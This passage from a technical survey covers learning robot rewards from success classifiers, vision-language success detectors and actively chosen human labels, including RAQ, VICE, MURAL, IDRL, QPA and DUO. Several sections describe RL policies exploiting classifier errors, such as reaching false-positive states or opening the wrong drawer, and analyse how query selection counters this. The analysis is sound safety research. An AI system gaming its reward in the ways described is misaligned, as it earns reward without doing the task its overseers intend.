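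The sum of $\log p$ over an attempt is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the policy is rewarded for looking successful at every step. Suppose one attempt scores 0.01 for four steps and then 0.99, while another stays at 0.3 for all five. The second has a much higher total, although the first almost certainly ends in success. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore derives an alternative objective for tasks that need to succeed only once, based on the chance of success in at least one step. That chance is 0.99 for the first attempt and 0.83 for the second. When a simulated arm threw a block at a target, both objectives gave about the same average distance from the target, but the alternative brought the block closer at its nearest point (0.25 compared with 0.36).

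### How a policy exploits the classifier

Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, including those the classifier gives in error. Even if the classifier wrongly reports success on only one image in a thousand, a robot that sees 20,000 images in training will come across about 20 such errors, and training will steer it back to the ones with the highest scores.

The classifier is most likely to make these errors in states unlike any in its training photographs. If every failure photograph shows the book on the table, the classifier has not been trained to reject a book held right in front of the camera. Singh and colleagues point out that a fixed set of failure examples prevents exploitation only if it covers every kind of state the robot could reach, which is rarely practical.

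Fu and colleagues tested a classifier whose failure examples all came from a robot moving at random. A simulated four-legged robot trained with this classifier learned to reach states that were classified as successes without doing the task. It started 3 metres from its goal and was still about 2.7 metres away after training.

### Asking about the highest score

Singh and colleagues let the robot ask for labels during training. Their method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), works as follows:

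1. The user provides some labelled images, and the program trains a classifier on them.
2. The robot practises, with $\log p(s)$ as its reward.
3. At fixed intervals, the program looks through the states the robot has visited since the last query and selects the one with the highest predicted probability of success.
4. The user looks at that image and answers "yes" or "no".
5. The program adds the image to the training set and updates the classifier, and the robot goes back to practising.

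The researchers set the interval by dividing the expected length of training by the label budget. Selecting the image takes almost no extra computation, because the method needs only one classifier.

Suppose the robot has visited three states since the last query:

| Predicted success | Reward per step | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.52 | −0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.19 |

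Entropy selects the second state and treats the other two as equally uninteresting. RAQ selects the first.

To see why this is sensible, suppose all three states are failures and a real success scores 0.90. Staying in the first state for 100 steps earns −3, while staying in the successful state earns −11. The policy will therefore favour the false positive over doing the task, and a "no" from the user removes that incentive. Staying in the second state earns −65, so the policy can already earn more elsewhere. A "no" there would make the classifier more accurate but would not change which behaviour earns the most.

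Singh and colleagues add that failures are much easier to collect than successes, so labeling states the classifier is unsure about would mostly produce more failures.

The rule misses successes that the classifier scores too low. If the photographs all show a book in the left-hand slot, the classifier may give a book in the right-hand slot a score of 0.03. As long as other states score higher, the rule never asks the user about that state, so the user can't correct the score. The rule also wastes labels once the robot succeeds regularly, because most answers then confirm what the classifier already predicts.

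Singh and colleagues write that in practice the entropy rule "does not actually produce very good results", but they report no experiment comparing it with their own rule, and they did not test random queries. The argument about false positives is good and also applies to other kinds of reward model, but the paper does not measure how much their rule helps.

### Using the robot's own states as failures

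Fu and colleagues' method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), prevents exploitation of the classifier without asking for any labels during training. The user provides only examples of success. The program treats every state the policy visits as a failure and keeps retraining the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the policy keeps returning to a false positive, that state appears more often among the failures, and its score falls.

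Real successes also end up among the failures once the robot starts to achieve them, but this does less harm than one might expect. If the program trains on equal numbers of examples from both groups, the ideal classifier gives a state the score

$$\frac{q(s)}{q(s)+\pi(s)},$$

where $q(s)$ is the state's share of the success examples and $\pi(s)$ its share of the policy's states. A state that makes up 10% of both scores 0.5. A false positive that makes up 10% of the policy's states but none of the success examples scores 0. The full method also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose each action, so that the learned reward itself converges to the logarithm of the probability of success.

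Fu and colleagues compared VICE with the classifier trained on random failures and with a reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

| Simulated task | Classifier with random failures | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

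On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than training on the true signal, which gives no reward until the robot happens to reach the goal. VICE's learned reward rises as the robot gets closer, so it guides the search.

The drawback is that the classifier needs many success examples. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing. With far fewer, the classifier can memorise the examples and give a low score to a success that looks slightly different.

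### What queries add to VICE

Singh and colleagues combined the two methods as VICE-RAQ. They also changed VICE to learn from stored experience, which greatly reduced the practice the robot needed. Finally, they removed the requirement that each success example include the robot's action, so a user can supply photographs alone.

The combined method keeps the same query rule but uses the answers differently. A "yes" adds the image to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure. The rule therefore helps by finding successes, not by catching false positives. The highest-scoring state is the one most likely to get a "yes", so the user's answers build up a more varied set of successes from the robot's own attempts.

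This makes the rule's weakness more serious. The image most likely to get a "yes" may be nearly identical to a photograph the program already has, so the label would add little. A rule that selects states that are both likely to be successes and unlike the existing examples might work better, but Singh and colleagues did not test one.

### Three tasks on a real robot

The researchers tested the methods on a robot arm whose only sensory input was 84-by-84-pixel camera images. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user provided 80 images of successful outcomes for each task. The table shows how often the finished policies succeeded in ten trials.

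| Task | Queries | Practice time | Plain classifier | Queries alone (RAQ) | VICE alone | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user labelled less than half a percent of the robot's steps. The shelf had more than one free slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest. If the reward had measured similarity to a single photograph, the robot would always have gone to the same slot.

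The differences between 0% and 100% are too large to be due to luck in the trials. The difference between ten successes and six is less certain ($p$ is about 0.09). More importantly, ten trials of a finished policy show how reliable that policy is, but not whether the robot would learn equally well if it trained again. In simulation, both RAQ and VICE varied a lot from one training run to the next.

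Those simulations started with ten success images per task and ran each method five times. VICE-RAQ did best overall, and its results varied much less by the end of training. On a door-opening task, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while training with the plain classifier or the true success signal failed in almost every run.

These results show that a few dozen labels collected during training can make a large difference. They don't show that the labels have to be for the highest-scoring states, because the baseline was VICE with no extra labels. A fair baseline would be VICE with the same number of random queries. Random queries would probably do badly early on, when almost every answer would be a "no", which VICE doesn't use, but they might do nearly as well as queries about the highest-scoring states once the robot succeeds often.

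Singh and colleagues thought 50 queries per task was still too many, and suggested that a classifier with a measure of model uncertainty could reduce the number.

### A classifier that keeps unfamiliar states plausible

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier with such a measure, but to guide exploration rather than to choose queries. An ordinary classifier may give every state the robot has visited a score near zero, even those on the way to the goal, so the reward can't guide the robot toward it.

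Their method scores a state by training the classifier twice, once with the state added to the data as a success and once with it added as a failure. Let $p_1$ be the probability of success according to the first model, and $p_0$ the probability of failure according to the second. The reward is

$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}.$$

If the state closely resembles hundreds of known failures, one added label hardly changes the first model, so $p_1$ stays small and the reward is low. If the state is unlike anything in the data, each model can fit the label it was given, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is close to one half.

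When the classifier treats every state separately, the reward has an exact formula. For a state that appears $G$ times among the success examples and $N$ times among the policy's states, it is

$$r(s)=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

A state that is not among the success examples scores 1/2 before the first visit, 1/3 after one visit and 1/10 after eight. An ordinary classifier would give it 0 after a single visit. The formula therefore encourages the robot to try new states and gradually avoid those that don't lead to success. A neural network also generalizes between similar states, so unfamiliar states that resemble the success examples score higher than other unfamiliar states.

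Training two networks for every state was far too slow, taking 15 to 21 seconds per state, or four to six hours per 1,000 steps of practice. Li and colleagues instead used meta-learning, training one network in advance so that a single small adjustment would approximate the effect of adding a label. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state and 39 to 74 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 20 to 48 seconds per 1,000 steps for an ordinary classifier.

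With 150 success examples per task, MURAL learned faster than VICE on seven simulated tasks, which included mazes, a robot arm and a robot hand. In another simulated maze, the success examples showed goals on the left but not the closer ones on the right. MURAL found the closer goals, while VICE headed for the ones in the examples and got stuck. RAQ has the same weakness as VICE with the right-hand slot, and exploration can help with it.

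MURAL makes no label queries after the initial examples. Its score would be a poor acquisition function because, like entropy, it does not distinguish model uncertainty from an even split in the data. A state that never appears in the data scores 1/2, as does one that appears 100 times in each group.

### How many yes-or-no labels are enough

Kong and Yang base their query rule on model uncertainty alone. After the exploration phase, their algorithm takes all the response functions that make similar predictions on the points selected so far, and selects the candidate on which two of these functions differ most. The selection doesn't depend on the answers, so the algorithm can choose all the queries in advance and the labeller can answer them in one sitting. The algorithm then fits a response function to the answers and gives a reward of 1 wherever the predicted chance of a "yes" is above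 one half.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows at most as

$$\frac{H d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, and each step may have its own reward function. The complexity of the response function is measured by $d$, which is roughly the number of features if the function is linear. The labeller's margin, $\Delta$, is the minimum distance between the chance of a "yes" and one half.

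The main step of the proof shows that after $N$ queries for one step of the task, any two plausible functions differ by at most about $d/\sqrt N$. Once this bound is smaller than the margin $\Delta$, every plausible function is on the correct side of one half for every candidate, so the program has the exact reward. This takes about $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries.

The bound does not depend on how accurate the policy must be. A better policy requires more practice in the environment but no more labels, because the reward is already exact. With a numerical reward, each extra digit of accuracy would require more labels.

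The guarantee requires a model that can represent the labeller's response function, a yes-or-no reward, and exploration that covers the states that matter. The margin must also hold everywhere, which is hard to satisfy when success has a threshold. If a drawer counts as open at 54 millimetres, a person watching a video will be close to guessing at 53 or 55. Kong and Yang also have a version of the guarantee that uses a weaker noise assumption.

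The test problem was small and artificial, with two steps, 20 states and five features, and the results are averages over 100 runs. With a margin of 0.05, the algorithm needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best possible policy, whereas random selection from the same data needed about 200. The robot experiments lack this kind of comparison, although in this test the labels came from a program and the model matched the true response function.

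The formula gives 20,000 queries for this problem even without its constants and logarithmic factors, so it greatly overestimates the number needed. It is more useful for showing which factors increase the number of labels needed. With 100 queries, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

### Vision-language models as judges of success

Many recent robot projects replace the task-specific classifier with a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. The model takes the instruction and a video of the attempt, and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. The user no longer has to photograph successes for every new task, but the model's classifications can still be wrong.

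*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Detectors trained specifically to recognise robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose models. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and more reasoning did not correct this.

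A bias towards success is especially harmful early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a detector correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the robot succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts. The detector will identify about 39 successes but count about 219 failures as successes, so about 85% of the rewarded attempts will be failures.

*RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding the toy above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer.

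One simple remedy for false positives is a stricter threshold. The reward model in *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if it gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives, but it may also exclude real successes to which the model gives a lower probability.

A threshold can't filter out failures that score as high as successes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained the robot on the simulator's own measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and these failures by only 1.6.

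Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot made little progress. The figure was 54%, little better than chance, when the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts.

The training method explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. It penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the frequency of each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 100%, where $r$ is the outcome's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For example, if the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, the frequencies are close to the actual figures. If successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.5 more than other failures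 and $\beta$ is 0.5, successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%, while other failures fall to 45%.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on task completion. Luo and colleagues largely removed the problem without labels by rescoring each attempt on images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. The method requires a way to redraw the scene.

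The detectors in *FailBench* and *CriticHack* are fixed models that evaluate every attempt without requesting human labels. VICE and MURAL receive all their human input at the start. Among the methods in this section, only RAQ, RAQ combined with VICE, and Kong and Yang's algorithm select their queries.

Active queries could also be useful for the newer detectors. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt as soon as the predicted success exceeds 0.6, and in one set of drawer attempts this happened for 89% of the wrong-drawer failures. A rule that selects the highest scores would therefore probably show a person one of these failures fairly soon, while an entropy rule would favour attempts with scores near one half. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and it is unclear how many corrections a model of this size would need to stop making the same mistake with other drawers.

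Better calibration would help decide when to ask for a label. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the attempts it gives a success probability of 0.8 are successful. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists VLAConf, a recent method that aims to provide calibrated confidence in task success. However, a detector calibrated on the robot's first attempts may not stay calibrated, because training changes which attempts the robot makes.

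### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

A book that falls just short of the slot gets the same "no" as a book on the floor. The classifier may still score the first one higher, but only because its image looks more like the success photographs. The reward is therefore misleading when visual similarity doesn't reflect progress. In a spiral maze, for example, a robot on the wrong side of a wall can be very close to the goal in a straight line but still have a long way to travel.

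Users also can't label a success until one exists. Singh's team could arrange a mug or a book by hand and photograph it. For a task like a backflip, users can't easily stage a success, and they may have to watch the robot practise for a long time before they can truthfully answer "yes" to a query.

Finally, the image may not show whether the task succeeded. A peg that stops just short of its hole can look the same as one that is fully inserted. On assembly tasks that depend on this kind of contact, none of the detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best detector's average across all tasks by a little over two percentage points.

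A person who labels the same unclear images will also give noisy answers, however well the program chooses its queries. A second camera or a force sensor might help by letting both the labeller and the classifier distinguish states that look identical in the original image.

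## Choosing queries that matter to the policy

A label is useful for training a robot only if it could change what the robot does. RAQ accounts for this by querying the states that the policy is most likely to seek out, but most acquisition functions measure only how much a label would improve the reward model.

### An accurate reward or a good policy

Suppose a task has three states, a, b and c, whose rewards are independent and Gaussian with mean 0. Their variances are 4, 1 and 1. Two policies might be the best. Both visit a, after which one goes to b and the other to c. The difference between their returns (the total rewards they collect) is

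$$[r(a)+r(b)]-[r(a)+r(c)]=r(b)-r(c).$$

The reward of a cancels, so it can't affect which policy is better. The table shows what happens if the labeller reveals exact rewards. The last column gives the average return the robot loses by sometimes choosing the worse policy.

| States queried | Total variance of the rewards | Variance of the difference in return | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 0.56 |
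| a | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| b and c | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that chooses queries to make its reward model accurate asks about *a* first. The answer removes two thirds of the variance but doesn't change the robot's chance of choosing the wrong policy. A query about *b* removes only a sixth of the variance but cuts the expected loss by about 70%.

This ranking depends on which policies might be best. If a third policy visits b and c but skips a, its return differs from the first policy's by $r(a)-r(c)$. This difference has a variance of 5, and state a becomes the best one to query.

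### Information-directed reward learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that looks for queries like the one about b. In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has only enough moves to collect a cherry and then either an apple or some corn, and both plausible routes miss the pear. To choose between the routes, the robot needs ratings for only the apple and the corn, whereas learning every reward equally well would take four ratings.

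The method, IDRL, works as follows:

1. The program draws several reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy on each. These candidate policies are all plausibly optimal, because each would be best if its reward function were the true one.
2. It selects the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It selects the query whose answer is expected to reveal the most about that difference.
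4. The labeller answers, the program updates the reward model, and the cycle repeats. The program can retrain the candidates in every cycle or only occasionally.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\pi_1,\pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\left(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid D\right),\qquad q^*\in\arg\max_q I\left(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y_q\mid D\right),$$

where $G(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, $D$ is the set of answers so far, $y_q$ is the answer to query $q$, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is information gain.

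Lindner and colleagues decided against maximising the information gain about which policy is best, because the program would have to track a distribution over all possible policies. It could also waste queries on distinguishing policies with nearly equal returns, where choosing the wrong one would reduce the return only slightly.

With a Gaussian process reward model, both steps have exact formulas. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ list how often each policy is expected to visit each state, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the rewards. The variance of the difference in return is then

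$$(f_1-f_2)^\top\Sigma\,(f_1-f_2).$$

In the three-state example, $f_1-f_2$ is $(0,1,-1)$, so the large variance of a does not affect the comparison between the two policies. The entropy of a Gaussian rises with its variance, so the program picks the pair of policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then the query that would reduce that variance the most.

The same formulas cover ratings of states, ratings of clips and comparisons, if the program treats a comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward. With a noise variance of 1, a rating of b would lower the variance of the difference in return from 2 to 1.5, and a comparison of b with c would lower it to 0.67. A real labeller's comparison would lower it less, because the labeller says only which is better, not by how much.

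For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues use a neural network trained on comparisons. They apply the Laplace approximation to its last layer and keep the other layers fixed, so the calculations stay almost the same. Training new candidate policies from scratch would take too long, so the program keeps three and updates them regularly. It takes its queries from clips of the current policy and the three candidates.

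### How much better the policies were

The clearest results come from a simulated corridor, where a robot must move forward and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of the robot's movement, and every method chose its clips from recordings of the same exploration policy. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings, where regret is the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

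| Selection method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain about the reward did no better than random selection because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the start, where the early policies moved, then clips further along as the policy improved. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. On the driving task from earlier sections, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain.

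The neural version of IDRL learned from 1,400 comparisons on each of eight standard simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. On average it learned faster than random selection and information gain. It was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on a two-legged walker and worse than random selection on HalfCheetah. Part of the average improvement came from the candidate policies, which supplied a wider pool of queries. On one task, however, IDRL did better without clips from those policies.

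IDRL also assumes that the robot will stay in one environment. In another environment, the robot might face a choice that depends on the reward of a, which IDRL did not need to learn in the first. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises.

### Queries about the worst mistake

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, also choose queries by their effect on behaviour. In their model, the user's cost for a path is a weighted sum of known features, and the robot learns the weights. Many different sets of weights lead to the same best path. When they drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task, the errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values.

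Let $P$ be the best path for weights $w_P$ and $Q$ the best for $w_Q$. The regret of choosing $P$ when the user's weights are really $w_Q$ is

$$r(w_P,w_Q)=\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c(Q,w_Q)},$$

where $c$ is the cost. If $Q$ would cost this user 10 and $P$ would cost 25, the regret is 2.5. The program adds the regret of the opposite mistake, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights, and shows the user the pair with the highest score. The answer counts against one of the two paths, so the largest plausible mistake becomes less likely. In simulation, this took fewer queries than a leading alternative.

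Measuring regret as a ratio makes it depend on parts the two paths share, which have no bearing on the choice between them. If two paths have costs of 1 and 3, the regret is 3. Adding the same stretch of road, with a cost of 10, to both paths lowers the regret to 13/11, or about 1.18. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses the difference in reward instead, so anything the two paths share, like state a, cancels.

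Maximum regret only works with comparisons between complete trajectories that are each optimal for some reward function. Lindner and colleagues could apply both methods in only one large test, the driving task, where IDRL found better policies with fewer queries.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

A pool of recorded clips contains only what the robot has done, which is a problem if the labeller most needs to see something rare or dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the program invent the behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model on recordings of random behaviour. This model learns which starting states are realistic and how each action changes the state. The program then synthesises a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

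$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is the acquisition function and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model. A larger $\lambda$ makes the query more realistic but usually less informative. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of classifiers learns to predict these labels.

Ideally, $J$ would be the expected improvement in the robot's performance after the answer, but calculating this is infeasible. In each round, ReQueST instead synthesises one trajectory for each of four simpler objectives:

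- **Uncertainty:** the trajectory on which the classifiers disagree most. For a single step, the score has the same formula as the sampled information gain.
- **High reward:** the trajectory with the highest predicted reward, which can expose false positives, as in RAQ.
- **Low reward:** the trajectory with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states.
- **Novelty:** the trajectory least like those with labels.

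In a navigation test, a robot had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started training in the corner near the goal, but the final test began in the opposite corner, near the trap. The baselines queried what the robot did during training, when it rarely went near the trap. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe states, and the robot ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST could query any position, so its reward model identified every unsafe state and the robot never entered the trap.

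The high-reward queries also exposed an error in the reward model. Early in training, the model had learned that rewards increased toward the upper right, so it predicted high rewards well beyond the goal. The program showed the user those positions, and the user labelled them neutral.

The researchers designed this test to favour imagined queries. When they tested the robot from its usual starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. A simulated car-racing task had no such change between training and testing, but ReQueST still outperformed the baselines because the baselines' queries rarely showed the car leaving the road. All the labels came from programs, and each result is an average of only three runs.

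ReQueST's improvement comes from its generative model and its four objectives. To separate their effects, Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with random samples from the same generative model. The objectives made learning faster in navigation and helped significantly in the racing game. Removing the uncertainty objective did the most harm in navigation, while removing the low-reward objective did the most harm in racing.

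A bad generative model would limit the usefulness of these queries. In navigation, the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand. In the racing game, the model had to predict images, and unrestricted optimisation produced queries that made no sense to a viewer. The researchers had to start each query from a real image and keep the rest consistent with the model's predictions. Such a model is hard to learn from recordings of a complex visual environment, and collecting those recordings through random behaviour may take the robot into unsafe states. Once learned, however, the same model can serve many tasks.

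### Old clips and a changed policy

PEBBLE and similar methods store past behaviour and reuse it to train the policy, and they draw their queries from the same store. People may therefore still be labelling clips of a robot's first attempts to stand up after it has learned to walk. The reward model may be most uncertain about these early clips, even though the current policy no longer behaves that way. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this mismatch explains why selecting queries by disagreement often fails to beat random selection.

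Methods that query only new behaviour avoid the problem. Language-model training can do this by having people compare answers from the current model. PEBBLE's usual settings draw clips from the latest 100 trajectories, so if the program picks clips at random, both clips in a pair come from the latest ten only 1% of the time.

Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a simple navigation task with a budget of eight comparisons. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement mostly showed places that the current policy didn't visit. Querying recent clips led to faster learning.

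On most tasks, their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), picks random clips from the latest ten trajectories. It also draws half of the policy's training data from these trajectories and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs. The table shows some of the final scores, averaged over five runs. PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement among three reward models, while QPA used only one.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
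|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA scored higher than PEBBLE in all 15 combinations of task and budget, and on the walking task it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. On the three robot-arm tasks, the differences were only 5 to 7 percentage points. The standard deviations were as high as 43 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

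QPA changes three things at once, so these scores don't show how much the queries contributed. The researchers also tested PEBBLE with only its query selection changed, on three walking and running tasks, and it improved considerably. Selecting queries at random from a good pool worked better than selecting them by disagreement from a poor one. In these tests, the choice of pool mattered more than the selection method, and improving the pool didn't require an uncertainty estimate.

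### Combining recency, uncertainty and variety

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, prefer to select clips by how likely the current policy would be to repeat them, since an old trajectory may still be relevant. For each stored trajectory they calculate

$$O(\tau)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

the log-probability that the current policy would take the same actions in the same states. They then measure how many standard deviations this is above the average for all stored trajectories. A trajectory two standard deviations above the average is twice as likely to be picked as one that is one above, and the program never picks one below the average.

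The program cuts the selected trajectories into clips, pairs them at random and discards any pair for which all three reward models predict the same preference. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. It then clusters the top pairs by how the predicted difference in reward changes from step to step, and queries one pair from each cluster.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with QPA, PEBBLE and three other methods on seven simulated tasks, with five runs each and between 200 and 10,000 comparisons. DUO did better than almost all the other methods on the three walking and running tasks, but slightly worse than QPA on the cheetah. With 1,000 comparisons on the four-legged robot, it did nearly as well as training on the true reward. On door opening, all the methods had similar success rates, but DUO needed only about 2,760 queries, while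 the others used almost all the queries they were allowed.

DUO's advantage comes partly from the timing of its queries. Because it drops similar pairs, it often makes fewer queries per round, so its budget lasts longer and covers more of the later, better behaviour. When the researchers spread out the other methods' queries in the same way on the four-legged robot, all of them improved, but DUO remained ahead. Removing any one of DUO's three criteria reduced its performance.

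QPA is the most informative comparison for DUO because it picks recent clips at random. DUO's lead over QPA suggests that choosing among relevant clips can still help. But the two methods also train their policies and reward models differently, so the tests don't isolate the effect of selection.

In the only test with human labels, one person taught the four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 queries, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could barely stand. One person and one trained robot per method are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

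### Better behaviour that the robot has not tried

On-policy queries, which are about what the current policy does, may never reveal anything better. Hu and colleagues tested this by taking 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole store of past behaviour, and performance fell. But that store contains only behaviour the robot has already tried, mostly under earlier and worse policies. The test shows that recent behaviour makes better queries than old behaviour, but gives little evidence about behaviour the robot has never tried.

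Hu and colleagues also argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm is responsible for finding new behaviour. Their algorithm rewards the policy for varying its actions, and performance dropped when they removed this incentive. Any new behaviour immediately becomes available for queries. This approach should work well for walking and running, where a slightly faster stride earns a slightly higher reward.

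On-policy querying works less well when the robot must pass through worse states to reach better ones, or when the danger is somewhere it rarely goes. The baselines in ReQueST's navigation test queried only the robot's own behaviour, and they never learned about the trap. Like RAQ, on-policy queries can also miss good behaviour that the reward model scores too low, because clips of that behaviour soon leave the recent pool once the policy stops producing it.

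In the three-state example, if the current policy visits only a and b, on-policy queries never cover c, although the choice of policy depends on it. If the program asks about the most uncertain state that the policy visits, it picks a, the only query that can't help. IDRL avoids both problems as long as one of its candidate policies visits c.

Recent clips are therefore a sensible default when the reward rises gradually, but tasks with rare dangers also need queries from another source. Feng and colleagues call IDRL promising but computationally demanding and did not test it, so it's unclear whether its more direct criterion would beat DUO on the same tasks.

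### Extra computing

QPA needs less computation than PEBBLE's disagreement rule because it trains one reward model instead of three and doesn't score queries. Hu and colleagues implemented it by changing about 20 lines of code. DUO still trains three reward models. It also evaluates the current policy on stored trajectories and clusters the pairs, but neither step requires training another policy.

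Maximum regret requires the best path for every sampled set of weights, which the program can calculate in advance. With 200 sets, there are 19,900 pairs to score. Scoring each pair takes little computation because maximum regret, unlike information gain, does not require averaging over the user's possible answers. ReQueST first trains a generative model, then solves four optimisation problems in every round.

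IDRL takes longer to run than the other methods, mainly because it trains extra policies. In the corridor tasks, it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but led to the higher regret shown in the table. The neural version took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with about 20 for random selection or information gain.

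A person could answer all 1,400 comparisons in less than two hours, so even if IDRL halved the number of labels, it would save at most an hour of labelling and use 60 more hours of GPU time.

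## Queries that people answer badly

Even a query about behaviour that matters to the policy can get a useless answer if the person can't tell which option is better. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The user's favourite speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. As with the drawer, bisection would split the range in the middle, for example by asking the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1. But hardly anyone can see the difference, so the answer will be little better than chance.

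### Volume removal

A robot may ask questions like this if it chooses them by volume removal, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed for comparisons. The program starts with a probability distribution over the reward weights, with a total of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. This shrinks the total, and the volume removed is the amount by which it shrinks. For a comparison, the expected amount is

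$$V=2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is again the average predicted probability that the labeller picks the first option.

$V$ depends only on the average prediction $\bar p$, so it reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever $\bar p$ is one half. If the two clips are identical, every set of weights predicts 50%, and the query gets the highest possible score. Either answer then halves the probability of every set of weights. This removes half of the volume but leaves the relative probabilities unchanged, so the program learns nothing. In the earlier example with five models, volume removal ranks queries A and C above B, even though B is the only one worth labelling.

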